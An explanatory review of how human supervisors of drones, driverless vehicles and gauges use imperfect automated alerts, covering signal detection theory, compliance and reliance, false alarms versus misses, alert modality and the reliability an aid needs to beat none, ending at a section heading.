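# How people use imperfect AI alerts when supervising several autonomous systems: visual, auditory and combined warnings

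## The monitoring task, the errors an alert can make, and what dependence means

Supervisory monitoring means watching autonomous systems, such as drones, robots or driverless vehicles, to notice when one needs intervention. A critical event is a change in one of these systems that the supervisor should detect, such as a failing rotor. Nobody can look at every system at once, so designers add alerts (also called warnings or alarms), which are automated messages that a critical event is or may be happening. Sometimes an alert comes when no critical event has happened, and sometimes a critical event happens without an alert. Both errors change what the supervisor looks at, acts on and fails to notice.

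The subject began in aviation and process control and now appears in discussions of AI in general. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output and intervening when they need to reduce a risk. Their framework lists an automated warning system as one optional technology that can support the overseer. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they caution that bad arrangements can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A supervisor whose alerts are mostly misleading is in a similar position.

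Suppose a supervisor is in charge of four delivery drones. The screen shows a grid of 24 values, six per drone: battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance, and whether the drone is near a no-fly zone. This layout comes from DroneWorld, the simulation that Das, Demberg and Feit built for *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026). The values change every couple of seconds, and each becomes critical when it crosses a fixed limit. No colour marks the crossing, so the supervisor finds out either by reading the value or from an automated assistant that warns of critical values. The assistant is right most of the time. How much should the supervisor depend on it, and how much do people actually depend on it?

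### One person, many vehicles

One person may be given four drones, or forty, to supervise mostly because of money and staffing. Mynavi News (2026), reporting on remote supervision of driverless vehicles in Japan, says operating costs and a shortage of workers push companies towards using one supervisor for several vehicles. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, calls the traditional arrangement of one screen per drone "cognitively infeasible" once a fleet grows from dozens of vehicles to thousands. It adds that current interfaces either overwhelm the operator with telemetry or hide uncertainty until failures cascade. An alert is meant to avoid both problems by showing little and calling for the operator's attention when it matters.

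A small staff can also cover a large fleet without watching it continuously. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per person, though the whole fleet may not be on the road at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer specific requests for information from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice.

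The ratio of 43 to one reflects how often the vehicles send requests and how long an answer takes, so it is not evidence that one person can monitor 43 vehicles. Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The arrangement also changes the consequences of an error. The vehicle's request serves as the alert, and remote assistants have no separate grid of numbers where they might notice a problem themselves. If the software does not detect a problem, it sends no request, and no remote assistant is watching the vehicle.

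Japanese rules take the opposite approach. When vehicles drive themselves under set conditions (Level 4 automation) and the person responsible for them is elsewhere, the operator must station a designated supervisor to check on the vehicles and respond when something goes wrong. The rules also require monitoring the operating state of the remote-monitoring system itself, according to Michinori Holdings and KDDI's *自動運転向けに AI が通信品質を自律的に最適化する通信技術実証を実施* (2026), a press release on a self-driving bus trial. This is sensible because a monitoring system can be silent either because it has nothing to report or because it has lost its connection.

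On 22 October 2026, KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, announced a tool for this kind of supervisor. When a vehicle or the monitoring system raises an alert, an AI model that handles both images and text analyses the camera pictures and vehicle data. It ranks the troubled vehicles by urgency and proposes a response with its reasons, such as an emergency call or sending someone to the site. The tool keeps monitoring after a vehicle has stopped and revises the ranking, because debris may fly in or the traffic may change while the supervisor is busy with another vehicle. The human makes the final decision. Mynavi News reports that trials start in November and that real use is planned for 2027 or later, so there are no results yet. If the analysis starts only after an alert, the tool will not analyse events that trigger no alert.

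The supervisor with four drones has a monitoring task. The numbers are always on the screen, so a supervisor who doubts the assistant can check them.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

At any moment a critical event is either present or absent, and the assistant either alerts or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. An alert is a hit if there is a critical event and a false alarm if there isn't. Silence is a miss if there is a critical event and a correct rejection if there isn't. A miss refers only to the assistant's failure to alert, because the supervisor may still catch the event by reading the grid. An event that the supervisor fails to catch is called an undetected event.

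Both errors occur in current systems, sometimes in large numbers. For example, *UAV-SwarmAgent* is AI software that turns one sentence from an operator into search routes for up to five drones and then reports what they find. In simulated missions, it reported a median of 37 image frames per mission. The median share of those frames that actually showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. Eleven missions failed, and in six of them a drone flew over the incident but the software did not report it. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) had no human participants, so it did not test whether operators would catch such errors.

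Suppose the shift of the supervisor watching the four drones is divided into 1,000 short observation windows, 20 of which contain a critical event. The assistant alerts on 90% of the events and gives a false alarm in 10% of the windows without one.

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No critical event | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

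Of 116 alerts, 18 are real, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that point to a real critical event) is 15.5%. This surprises most people, because an instrument that detects 90% of events and gives false alarms in only 10% of quiet windows is a good one. The value is low mainly because the base rate, or how common events are, is low. There are so many more quiet windows than events that 10% of the windows is a larger number than 90% of the events.

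The same table shows why a reliability percentage needs a definition. The assistant is right in 900 of 1,000 windows, so one could call it 90% reliable. An assistant that never alerts would be right in 980 windows, or 98%. Some researchers define reliability as the share of critical events that get an alert, others as the share of alerts that are true, and others as the share of all cases classified correctly. The same percentage can therefore describe very different experiences for the operator.

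The standard account of these errors is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, includes a primer on the simplest version, in which all the evidence about an event sits on one scale from weak to strong. Readings vary, so a healthy rotor sometimes vibrates a lot and a failing one sometimes runs smoothly for a moment. The readings form two overlapping bell curves, one for noise alone and one for a real signal. A detector alerts on every reading above a chosen threshold, so it misses real signals that fall below the threshold and gives false alarms when noise alone exceeds it.

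Two quantities describe such a detector. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. If the curves lie on top of each other, d' is zero and the detector is guessing. The other quantity is the criterion, the position of the threshold. It is flexible, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes, and an observer can move it to suit the payoffs of each outcome. To find d' from observed behaviour one takes

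d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the mean of a standard bell curve. For the drone assistant that is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56.

Moving the threshold leaves d' as it was and trades one error for the other. Here is the same detector, with d' at 2.56, at three settings, over the same 1,000 windows with 20 events:

| Threshold | Events that get an alert | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | A miss must cost this many false alarms |
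|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59% | 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% | 3.4 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 49 |
| Low | 98% | 31% | 19.6 | 299 | 6% | 355 |

The last column answers the question of where the threshold ought to be, for a detector whose output decides the action. The rule is in Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. Let P be the probability of an event, and suppose for simplicity that correct outcomes cost nothing. The best threshold then lies at the reading where

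β = (1 − P)/P × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss),

and β is how many times likelier that reading is with an event than without one. With 20 events in 1,000 windows, (1 − P)/P is 49. The middle threshold sits where the two curves cross, at β = 1, so it is the best choice exactly when a miss costs as much as 49 false alarms. For a drone over a busy street that is not an outlandish price. If a false alarm costs a one-second glance and a miss costs a crash, even the low threshold looks defensible on paper.

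Designers tend to set the alert threshold low. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. To minimize misses, the system alarms at the slightest deviation, and most of its alarms are false. They also describe the resulting "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which operators who have met many false alarms respond more slowly or less often. The cost formula leaves out this effect because it counts the 299th false alert as no worse than the first. The drone interface in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) instead lets the operator adjust the threshold during the flight, using a slider that runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

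The base rate matters just as much when interpreting experiments. Wiczorek and Meyer gave some of their participants an alarm system with a d' of 2.6, almost the same as the drone assistant's. Its positive predictive value was 90%, against 15.5% for the drones, because half of all cases in the experiment were faulty, compared with one window in fifty in the drone example. Laboratories need frequent events, since a participant who sees only two in an hour provides almost no data. Participants therefore often work with alerts that are far more likely to be correct than the same detector's alerts would be in service. A finding that people obey alerts too little or too much in the laboratory does not carry over to rare events without an adjustment for the base rate.

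### Compliance, reliance and what each one costs

Dependence is the general term for letting an alert system guide attention and action. It has two parts, compliance and reliance, which Meyer distinguished in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* using a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor. Compliance is acting on an alert when it sounds or appears, as when a pilot reacts every time the ice warning lights up. Reliance is assuming that all is well, and looking elsewhere, while the alert system is silent, as when a pilot never checks for ice as long as the light is off. A pilot may do one without the other. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), found that participants used warnings less well than they could have, whether the warnings were valid or not, and its results hinted that trust in a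 warning system has these two dimensions.

The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because false alarms and misses should affect them differently. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain that false alarms should weaken compliance, because people learn that most alerts lead nowhere and respond late or, in extreme cases, not at all. Misses should weaken reliance. Once people learn that silence may hide an event, they go back to checking the raw data, which takes their eyes off everything else. Experiments need to test whether the effects are this separate, since a person who has lost trust in an alert system for one reason may well trust both its alerts and its silence less.

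A real event is more probable after an alert and less probable during silence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows from the theory that a perfectly rational supervisor should therefore accept weaker evidence after an alert and demand stronger evidence during silence. With the drone assistant, the probability of an event is 2% before any information, 15.5% after an alert, and about 0.2% during silence (2 windows in 884). By the formulas in Meyer and Kuchar, the supervisor's own criterion, β, should fall to a ninth of its usual value after an alert from this assistant and rise to nine times its usual value during silence.

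People adjust their criterion to base rates and payoffs, but usually too little, both in laboratory tasks and in inspection work. Psychologists call this tendency "sluggish beta." Meyer and Kuchar describe an early study in which participants listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue that was sometimes wrong. Participants generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly valid they seemed to rely on it too much and stop listening closely, even though listening could still have been more accurate than following the cue.

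Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance on the same scale. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, deciding from pictures of bars whether to sort out a product or let it pass, first alone and then with a red or green cue under the picture. Compliance was how far a participant's criterion dropped, relative to working alone, when the cue was red. Reliance was how far it rose when the cue was green. Half the participants had a good alarm system, with a higher d' than an unaided person could achieve on the task, and half had a poor one with a d' of about 1. The students with the good system did not follow it enough, though feedback after each decision helped. The students with the poor system followed it anyway, and feedback did not stop them. Self-confidence had no effect on reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat such a system as a teammate and give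 its opinion some weight, whether or not it judges better than they do. The experiment used one task and one visual cue, and varied only the quality of the aid and the feedback. Its results do suggest that it is too simple to say either that people over-trust machines or that they under-trust them.

Many studies of how people work with AI use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to mean too much and too little dependence, including compliance. Both terms imply that there is a right amount of dependence, which different studies define differently.

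The harm from relying on the assistant is easy to underestimate without a calculation. Suppose the supervisor of the four drones would find 70% of critical events by reading the grid without the assistant, and the assistant alerts on 90%. Suppose also that the supervisor obeys every alert and that the two make errors independently. An event then goes undetected only if the assistant misses it (10%) and the supervisor overlooks it too (30%). This happens for 3% of events, so together they catch 97%.

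But a person with a good assistant scans less. Suppose the supervisor's own reading of the grid now finds only 20% of events. The undetected share becomes 10% × 80%, or 8%, and the pair catches 92%. Undetected events have risen from 3 in 100 to 8 in 100, more than two and a half times as many. The change looks milder on a chart of detection rates, which shows a drop from 97% to 92%, still far better than 70%. The supervisor would hardly notice the decline, because the assistant misses only two events in 1,000 windows, so scanning less adds on average one undetected event per 1,000 windows. In return, the supervisor doesn't have to pore over 884 silent windows. Many supervisors would accept that trade, and if they have other work to do, it may even be the right one.

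In this example, weak compliance leads to more missed events than heavy reliance. If the supervisor still catches 70% of events by scanning but, worn down by 98 false alerts, ignores every second alert, the pair catches only 83.5% of events, even though scanning picks up some of the events behind the ignored alerts. With a supervisor who barely looks at the grid but follows every alert, the pair catches 92%. This ranking depends on the numbers. A lower threshold makes reliance safer, because fewer events occur without an alert, but it also makes compliance harder to keep up.

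The assumption of independence, which Meyer and Kuchar also make explicitly, is questionable. A slowly draining battery may fail to trigger the assistant's limit and also escape the supervisor's notice, in both cases because nothing about it stands out. In the worst case, the supervisor would overlook every event that the assistant misses, and the pair would catch 90%, no more than the assistant alone. A supervisor is most valuable as a backup when the events they tend to miss differ from those the assistant misses.

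Counting only detections overstates how well the person and the aid perform together, since each adds false alarms as well as hits. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible combined d', which accounts for both hits and false alarms. Two detectors with a d' of 1 each reach about 1.3 together. When the human has a d' of 1 and the aid has 2, the combination reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If the aid has only 0.5, the combination reaches 1.08, so the aid adds little. These are upper limits that assume the person weights the aid perfectly. People who trust a poor aid too much can do worse than they would without it, and they do worse than the aid alone if they trust an excellent one too little.

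The evidence is mixed on whether scanning falls off as the example supposes. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that Onnasch and colleagues review, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system watched several displays for failures. The alarm system was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time. The more reliable the system was, the less people monitored, and those with the most reliable systems were worse and slower at catching the failures that the system missed. Hours of practice did not help. Other studies in the same review found that people adapted their monitoring to the system's reliability almost perfectly.

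Onnasch and colleagues ran their own experiment with 65 students, who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm. The other four had a visual alarm that never gave a false alarm but missed some failures, alerting on 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of them. Counting detections by the alarm and the person together, every group with an alarm did better on the gauges than the group without one, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best. The group with the least reliable alarm put more effort into monitoring and did worse on one of the other tasks, which the detection rate on the gauges alone would not have shown. The experiment varied only reliability and gave each participant one set of gauges, so it doesn't show what happens when people have to divide their attention among several vehicles.

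### Seen, heard or both

The assistant's alerts could take the form of a flashing cell in the grid, a tone, a spoken "drone 3, battery low", a buzz on the wrist, or some combination. An alert's modality is the sense it addresses. Three ideas from the psychology of attention lead to predictions about modality, some of which conflict.

According to multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate supplies of attention, so two visual tasks compete more than a visual task and an auditory one. The supervisor of the four drones is already reading 24 numbers and may miss a visual alert on the far side of the screen, but can hear a sound wherever they are looking. If the theory is right, supervisors should respond faster and more completely to auditory alerts, with little harm to their reading of the grid. The benefit should also grow with the number of drones, because each one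 adds to what the supervisor has to watch.

Auditory preemption is the idea that a sound that starts suddenly interrupts the task in hand. A person can leave a blinking light for two seconds to finish reading a number, but it is hard to postpone hearing a tone, and a spoken message is lost if one does not listen at once. Like the multiple-resources account, auditory preemption predicts a fast response to the alert. It makes the opposite prediction for the ongoing task, which is that the supervisor will lose track of it and read the grid less well. Researchers therefore need to measure performance on the interrupted task, as well as the response to the alert, to distinguish the two ideas.

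Because of preemption, the effect of the assistant's errors also depends on modality. With the middle threshold, there are more than five false alerts for each true one. The supervisor can let some of them pass with little disruption if they are visual, but if they are sounds, each of the 98 interrupts whatever the supervisor was doing. False alerts should therefore do more harm when they are auditory, and the case for sound should weaken as the positive predictive value falls.

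Redundancy gain is the idea that people are more likely to notice a message sent over two channels than over one. Suppose that the supervisor would notice 80% of visual alerts and 90% of tones, and that failures to notice are independent. An alert using both would then go unnoticed only 2% of the time. Combining channels does not reduce misses, however, because two of the 20 critical events trigger no alert at all. It could conceivably make matters worse for those two events, if a supervisor who feels sure of noticing every alert stops looking at the grid. A combined alert also occupies both eyes and ears, so it loses the advantage that the multiple-resources idea predicts for using only one channel.

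The interface in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* matches the modality to the strength of the evidence. When the software's score nears the threshold, an indicator silently turns yellow. When the score passes the threshold, the indicator turns red and a single chime plays. If the score stays above the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts to flash. The paper claims that these steps prevent alert fatigue while ensuring that operators notice critical events. The scheme reserves preemption for the alerts most likely to be true and uses redundancy only above the threshold. Combining all three ideas is reasonable, but a good result would not show which of them was right.

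## Drone pilots with warnings that miss faults or raise false alarms

Detection scores alone cannot separate weak compliance from heavy reliance, because a pilot who notices an alert but puts off responding can miss as many events as one who was never going to look at the gauges. Eye movements can distinguish the two. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports eye movements recorded while people flew a simulated drone with an alarm that was often wrong.

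The drone flights and the follow-up laboratory experiment varied how reliable the alarm was and what kind of error it tended to make. Every alert was a sound, and each person monitored only one drone or one gauge.

### Four alarms for one drone

Thirty-nine student pilots flew ten mission legs each, the first for practice. Their main job was to fly to a set of coordinates, circle the target there, and use the camera to answer a question about it, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. Along the way they searched the camera picture for small camouflaged targets. They also watched gauges that showed the health of the aircraft's systems. Ten failures occurred over the session, some while the pilot was only steering and others while inspecting a target. Each failure lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot had not reported it by then, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded.

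One group had no alarm for these failures, a second had a perfectly reliable one, and the other two had alarms that the researchers call 60% reliable, apparently counting four errors against ten failures. The false-alarm-prone version gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone version missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew which type of error to expect but not how often it would occur.

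If the false alarms were in addition to the ten failures, nine of the twelve alerts from the false-alarm-prone version were real, a positive predictive value of 75%. That would be much higher than the 15.5% for the hypothetical drone assistant in the previous section.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, pilot busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
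| Time to report a failure, pilot busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at gauges, pilot busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Camouflaged targets found, pilot only steering | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of gaze on camera picture, only steering | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Share of gaze on gauges, only steering | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

When the pilots were only steering, every group detected every failure. With any alarm, they took between 2.2 and 3.4 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds without one. Failure detection got worse only when they were busy.

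Pilots with the miss-prone alarm knew it might stay silent during a failure, so they kept checking the gauges, and spent more than three times as much of their gaze there as pilots with the perfect alarm. This left less attention for the camera picture, which received about 13 percentage points less of their gaze than in the perfect-alarm group, and they found fewer camouflaged targets. When the alarm did sound, they looked at the gauges within four seconds, as promptly as the other pilots. As Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts, they still complied with the alarm when it sounded but relied only weakly on its silence.

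These pilots looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm, but still detected fewer failures when they were busy.

Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts were slow to act on it. When it sounded while they were zooming in on a building, they continued for another 16 seconds, on average, before looking at the gauges, nearly as long as pilots with no alarm took to look there unprompted. They then spent more time checking whether the failure was real, and responded after 23 seconds on average. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so it is not surprising that these pilots reported fewer than half of the failures, although the alarm had signaled nine out of ten.

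Wickens and colleagues estimated that the extra check took 7.5 seconds, based on the difference between the increase in response time and the increase in the delay before the first look. This estimate is uncertain because pilots without an alarm reported failures after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked at the gauges after 19, which is impossible if both averages cover the same failures. The 16-second delay is large enough that the main finding still holds, but the split between looking late and checking slowly is approximate.

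Other parts of the data need the same caution. Judging by the statistical tests, the main performance analyses seem to have included about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven to eight per group, and each pilot faced ten failures. The effects on failure detection and on the speed of the first look were still strong. The effect on camouflaged targets was marginal (p = 0.10), and pilots with no alarm found the most targets, which is not what we would expect if alarms free up attention. The gaze shares over all four areas of the screen add up to more than 100% in every group, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the absolute values.

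### Do false alarms also weaken reliance?

The flights repeated part of an earlier pair of experiments, which had 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Dixon and Wickens (2006) described those experiments in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. They reported that false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance are "relatively independent".

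One result in the eye-movement data does not fit that conclusion well. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm directed 11.3% of their gaze at the gauges while the alarm was silent, twice the share in the perfect-alarm group and about the same as pilots with no alarm. They had little reason to look, because nearly every failure set off an alert. If false alarms weakened only compliance, these pilots would have ignored the gauges until they heard an alert. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made them distrust the system in general. The glances interfered little with watching the camera picture, however. These pilots found somewhat fewer camouflaged targets than the perfect-alarm group, but the difference was not reliable.

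More errors and a more sensitive measure were needed, and *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used both. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place on the upper part of a screen. The lower part held a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A bar showed the thousands and a needle the hundreds, and the student had to work out whether the total was within a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The range changed with each new 30-second trial. When the alarm detected a failure, a synthetic voice said "one".

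Each student completed 80 trials after practice, and the gauge failed on 40 of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The false-alarm-prone alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave a spoken warning on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone alarm never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%.

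To measure reliance, the researchers looked at tracking error in the first 5 to 12 seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. A student who relied on the alarm would have ignored the gauge during those seconds and concentrated on the joystick. Average error was 182 with the miss-prone alarm and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper lists 98 for no alarm and 131 for the perfect alarm, but these two figures are probably swapped, since it describes the perfect alarm as the better of the two. In either case, students with false alarms tracked much worse than students with a perfect alarm, even on trials without a spoken alert.

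False alarms were clearly worse than misses for monitoring the gauge itself. Students had a d' of 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone alarm, 2.61 with the miss-prone alarm and 3.03 with no alarm. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert from the false-alarm-prone alarm, but 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone alarm, about the same as with a perfect one. Misses therefore did not affect compliance, while false alarms appeared to harm both compliance and reliance.

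Dixon and colleagues count the students' agreement with only 35% of the false alarms as further evidence of low compliance. That seems to understate the alarms' influence, because the same group reported a failure on only 8% of trials when the voice was silent and nothing was wrong. The false alarms slowed the students and still led them to make about eleven wrong reports each. They could have matched the unaided group by ignoring the voice altogether, but evidently they couldn't.

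The paper offers three possible explanations for why false alarms would make people check a gauge when no alarm is sounding, and its data allow a rough test of each.

One possible explanation is auditory preemption, in which a spoken alert pulls attention away from the ongoing task. The false-alarm-prone voice alerts interrupted students on 72 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect alerts and 8 for the miss-prone ones. But the tracking measure covered only the time before the alert in each trial, and any alert in the previous trial came at least 18 seconds before that trial ended. To explain the result, an interruption would have to affect tracking well into the next trial.

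Another possible explanation is general distrust. A false alarm is obvious as soon as the person checks the gauge, while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms could do more to convince people that the whole device is faulty. But misses were hard to overlook in this experiment. The screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, and students with the miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the failures it missed. They knew the alarm was bad, yet they still responded instantly when it went off. False alarms may have made students distrust the whole device, but misses did not, and the visibility of the errors does not explain the difference. It may simply be that false alarms are more annoying.

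The remaining explanation is that the students were preparing for the next alert. With the false-alarm-prone alarm, an alert came on nine trials out of ten, and 44% of those alerts were false. A student would almost certainly have to read the gauge within a few seconds, so it made sense to work out the permitted range in advance. Dixon and colleagues object that these students were slower to decide once the alert came, but a person can prepare and still check again, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. Preparation fits the tracking data best, and if it is right, the students weren't doubting that silence meant no fault.

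Preparation is a less convincing explanation for the drone flights, where a dozen alerts were spread over nine legs and the gauges were easy to read. General distrust is still the better guess for why those pilots kept looking, so the two experiments may have produced similar results for different reasons.

More recent evidence favours the view that people's responses to alarms and to silences are independent. In a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier experiments and distinguished following an alarm blindly from following it after checking. Blind compliance with alarms rose with their positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Blind reliance on silences rose with their negative predictive value, the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. In a further experiment, 125 people tracked a target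 while an imperfect aid helped them look for threats in pictures. They used feedback after each trial to adapt their responses to alarms and to silences separately.

By that account, the students with the false-alarm-prone voice should have trusted its silence completely, since a silent trial never contained a failure. But only eight of their 80 trials were silent, so they had little chance to learn this. The measures also differed. Schuler examined whether people verified the aid's recommendation, while Dixon and colleagues measured tracking before the student could know whether an alert was coming. People could adapt to alerts and silences separately and still glance at a gauge beforehand because they expect to need it. The distinction matters less for design than for theory, because a glance at the gauge takes the same attention from tracking whatever prompted it.

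The evidence is also mixed on whether false alarms do more harm overall than misses. Dixon and colleagues mention similar effects in a simulation by Levinthal and Wickens in which one person supervised two or four drones. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a cockpit experiment in which miss-prone alerts did more harm. The extreme proportions in the gauge experiment limit what it can show about ordinary alarms, since few designers would install a device that sounds on 80% of the occasions when nothing is wrong.

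### How reliable must an alarm be to beat no alarm?

In both experiments, people with a 60% reliable alarm did worse on part of their work than people with no alarm. An alarm must become better than none somewhere between 60% and 100% reliability, and Wickens and Dixon tried to find that point in a 2007 synthesis.

*Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes a review of 16 studies. A study qualified if participants could see all the raw data available to the aid, if it had a comparison condition without the aid, if the aid's reliability could be calculated, and if participants knew or had experienced that the aid made mistakes. The studies provided 35 comparisons, each scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference.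 A few comparisons scored +2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability.

Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below about 70%, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it. Wickens and Colcombe put this threshold at around 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore it.

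The threshold rests on fairly little evidence. Scoring results by statistical significance counts a large effect in a small study as zero if it narrowly misses the cut-off, and gives a trivial effect in a very large study the full score. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis with effect sizes, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of them from the original set. Their fitted line crossed zero benefit at 65% reliability, close to the original threshold, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped.

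Only two of the 12 studies, the drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens and the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, found that an aid made performance worse. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two, there is no crossing point between harming and helping to estimate. The general threshold for imperfect automation therefore largely reflects how people at one laboratory performed when they had to do several things at once.

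Having competing tasks may be the important condition. In the table that Rein and colleagues compiled, participants with only one task did better with the aid in every comparison, including two with very large benefits at 67% reliability. The aid did harm only in experiments with competing tasks, and only on a task that was not the main one. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that competing tasks were the reason. Still, a supervisor of several drones can't check every alert as easily as a person with nothing else to do.

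An alarm's reliability also depends on whether correct rejections count, meaning the cases where it rightly stays silent. In the gauge experiment they count, because each quiet trial is a separate event. The table's figure of 64% for two of the alarms in the drone experiments can be reproduced only by leaving them out, since nobody can say how many separate times a gauge did not fail during a flight. The drone assistant from the previous section is 90% reliable if correct rejections count, which is well above any proposed threshold, but only 15% reliable (18 of 118 cases) if they don't.

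Rein and colleagues had this problem when they evaluated a tool that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The tool scored above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of correct rejections and below it when they counted none. They tried positive predictive value as an alternative but found no reliable relationship between it and the benefit of an aid. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which cases to count.

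Above a certain accuracy, an aid is better than none, but even a very good aid may help people less than its accuracy would allow. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid that reported how certain it was and had a d' of 3, well above the detectors discussed so far. The researchers compared each team of person and aid with several mathematical models, which ranged from perfect to very inefficient use of both sources of information. The teams performed close to the least efficient models, and they combined their information less efficiently than pairs of people did.

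### Misses that people can excuse

Every miss counts equally in a reliability percentage, but people may weigh misses differently, particularly when an AI overlooks something they can see at a glance.

Romy Müller, a psychologist in Dresden, tested this with image recognition for driverless trains. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, 33 participants saw 48 sequences of ten pictures showing people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. There was no real AI, and Müller placed the patches by hand to control the errors. Some sequences contained what she calls plausible misses, where the AI failed to mark people who were relatively hard to make out because they were small, poorly lit against the background, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Others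 contained implausible misses, where it failed to mark people in plain view. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

Perfect detection scored 95.0, plausible misses 66.2 and implausible misses 53.9. Most of the drop came from missing anyone at all, which lowered ratings by about 29 points even when the miss was plausible. Implausible misses lowered them by about 12 more. Ratings were only around 70 even when the missed person was barely visible.

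Participants' ratings of the AI depended more on how dangerous a mistake was than on how plausible it was. They rated the AI 36.3 when it missed a partly hidden or otherwise hard-to-see person on the tracks right in front of the train, and 81.9 when it missed such a person far away and clear of the tracks. They marked it down for the dangerous miss even though an instruction video had explained that the AI could not judge risk and only had to detect people.

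In her second experiment, with 33 new participants, an AI that wrongly marked an object as a person scored better (78.8) than one with plausible misses (65.3). Much of that gap reflected danger, because the missed people were sometimes on the tracks and the falsely marked objects almost never were. Among people and objects clear of the tracks and at least 40 metres away, the two errors scored about the same. Participants saw each sequence without markings first and could inspect every error at leisure. The results therefore give some support to the idea that false alarms seem worse elsewhere partly because they are easier to notice, though the gauge experiment gave it little support.

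However, Müller measured people's evaluations, not their monitoring. Her participants worked without time pressure, and because looking was their only task, they did not have to decide whether to look. A low rating might lead a supervisor to check more often, or only to complain. Müller cites work by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance without reducing their trust in it.

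## Warnings seen or heard at different false alarm rates: pilots and drivers

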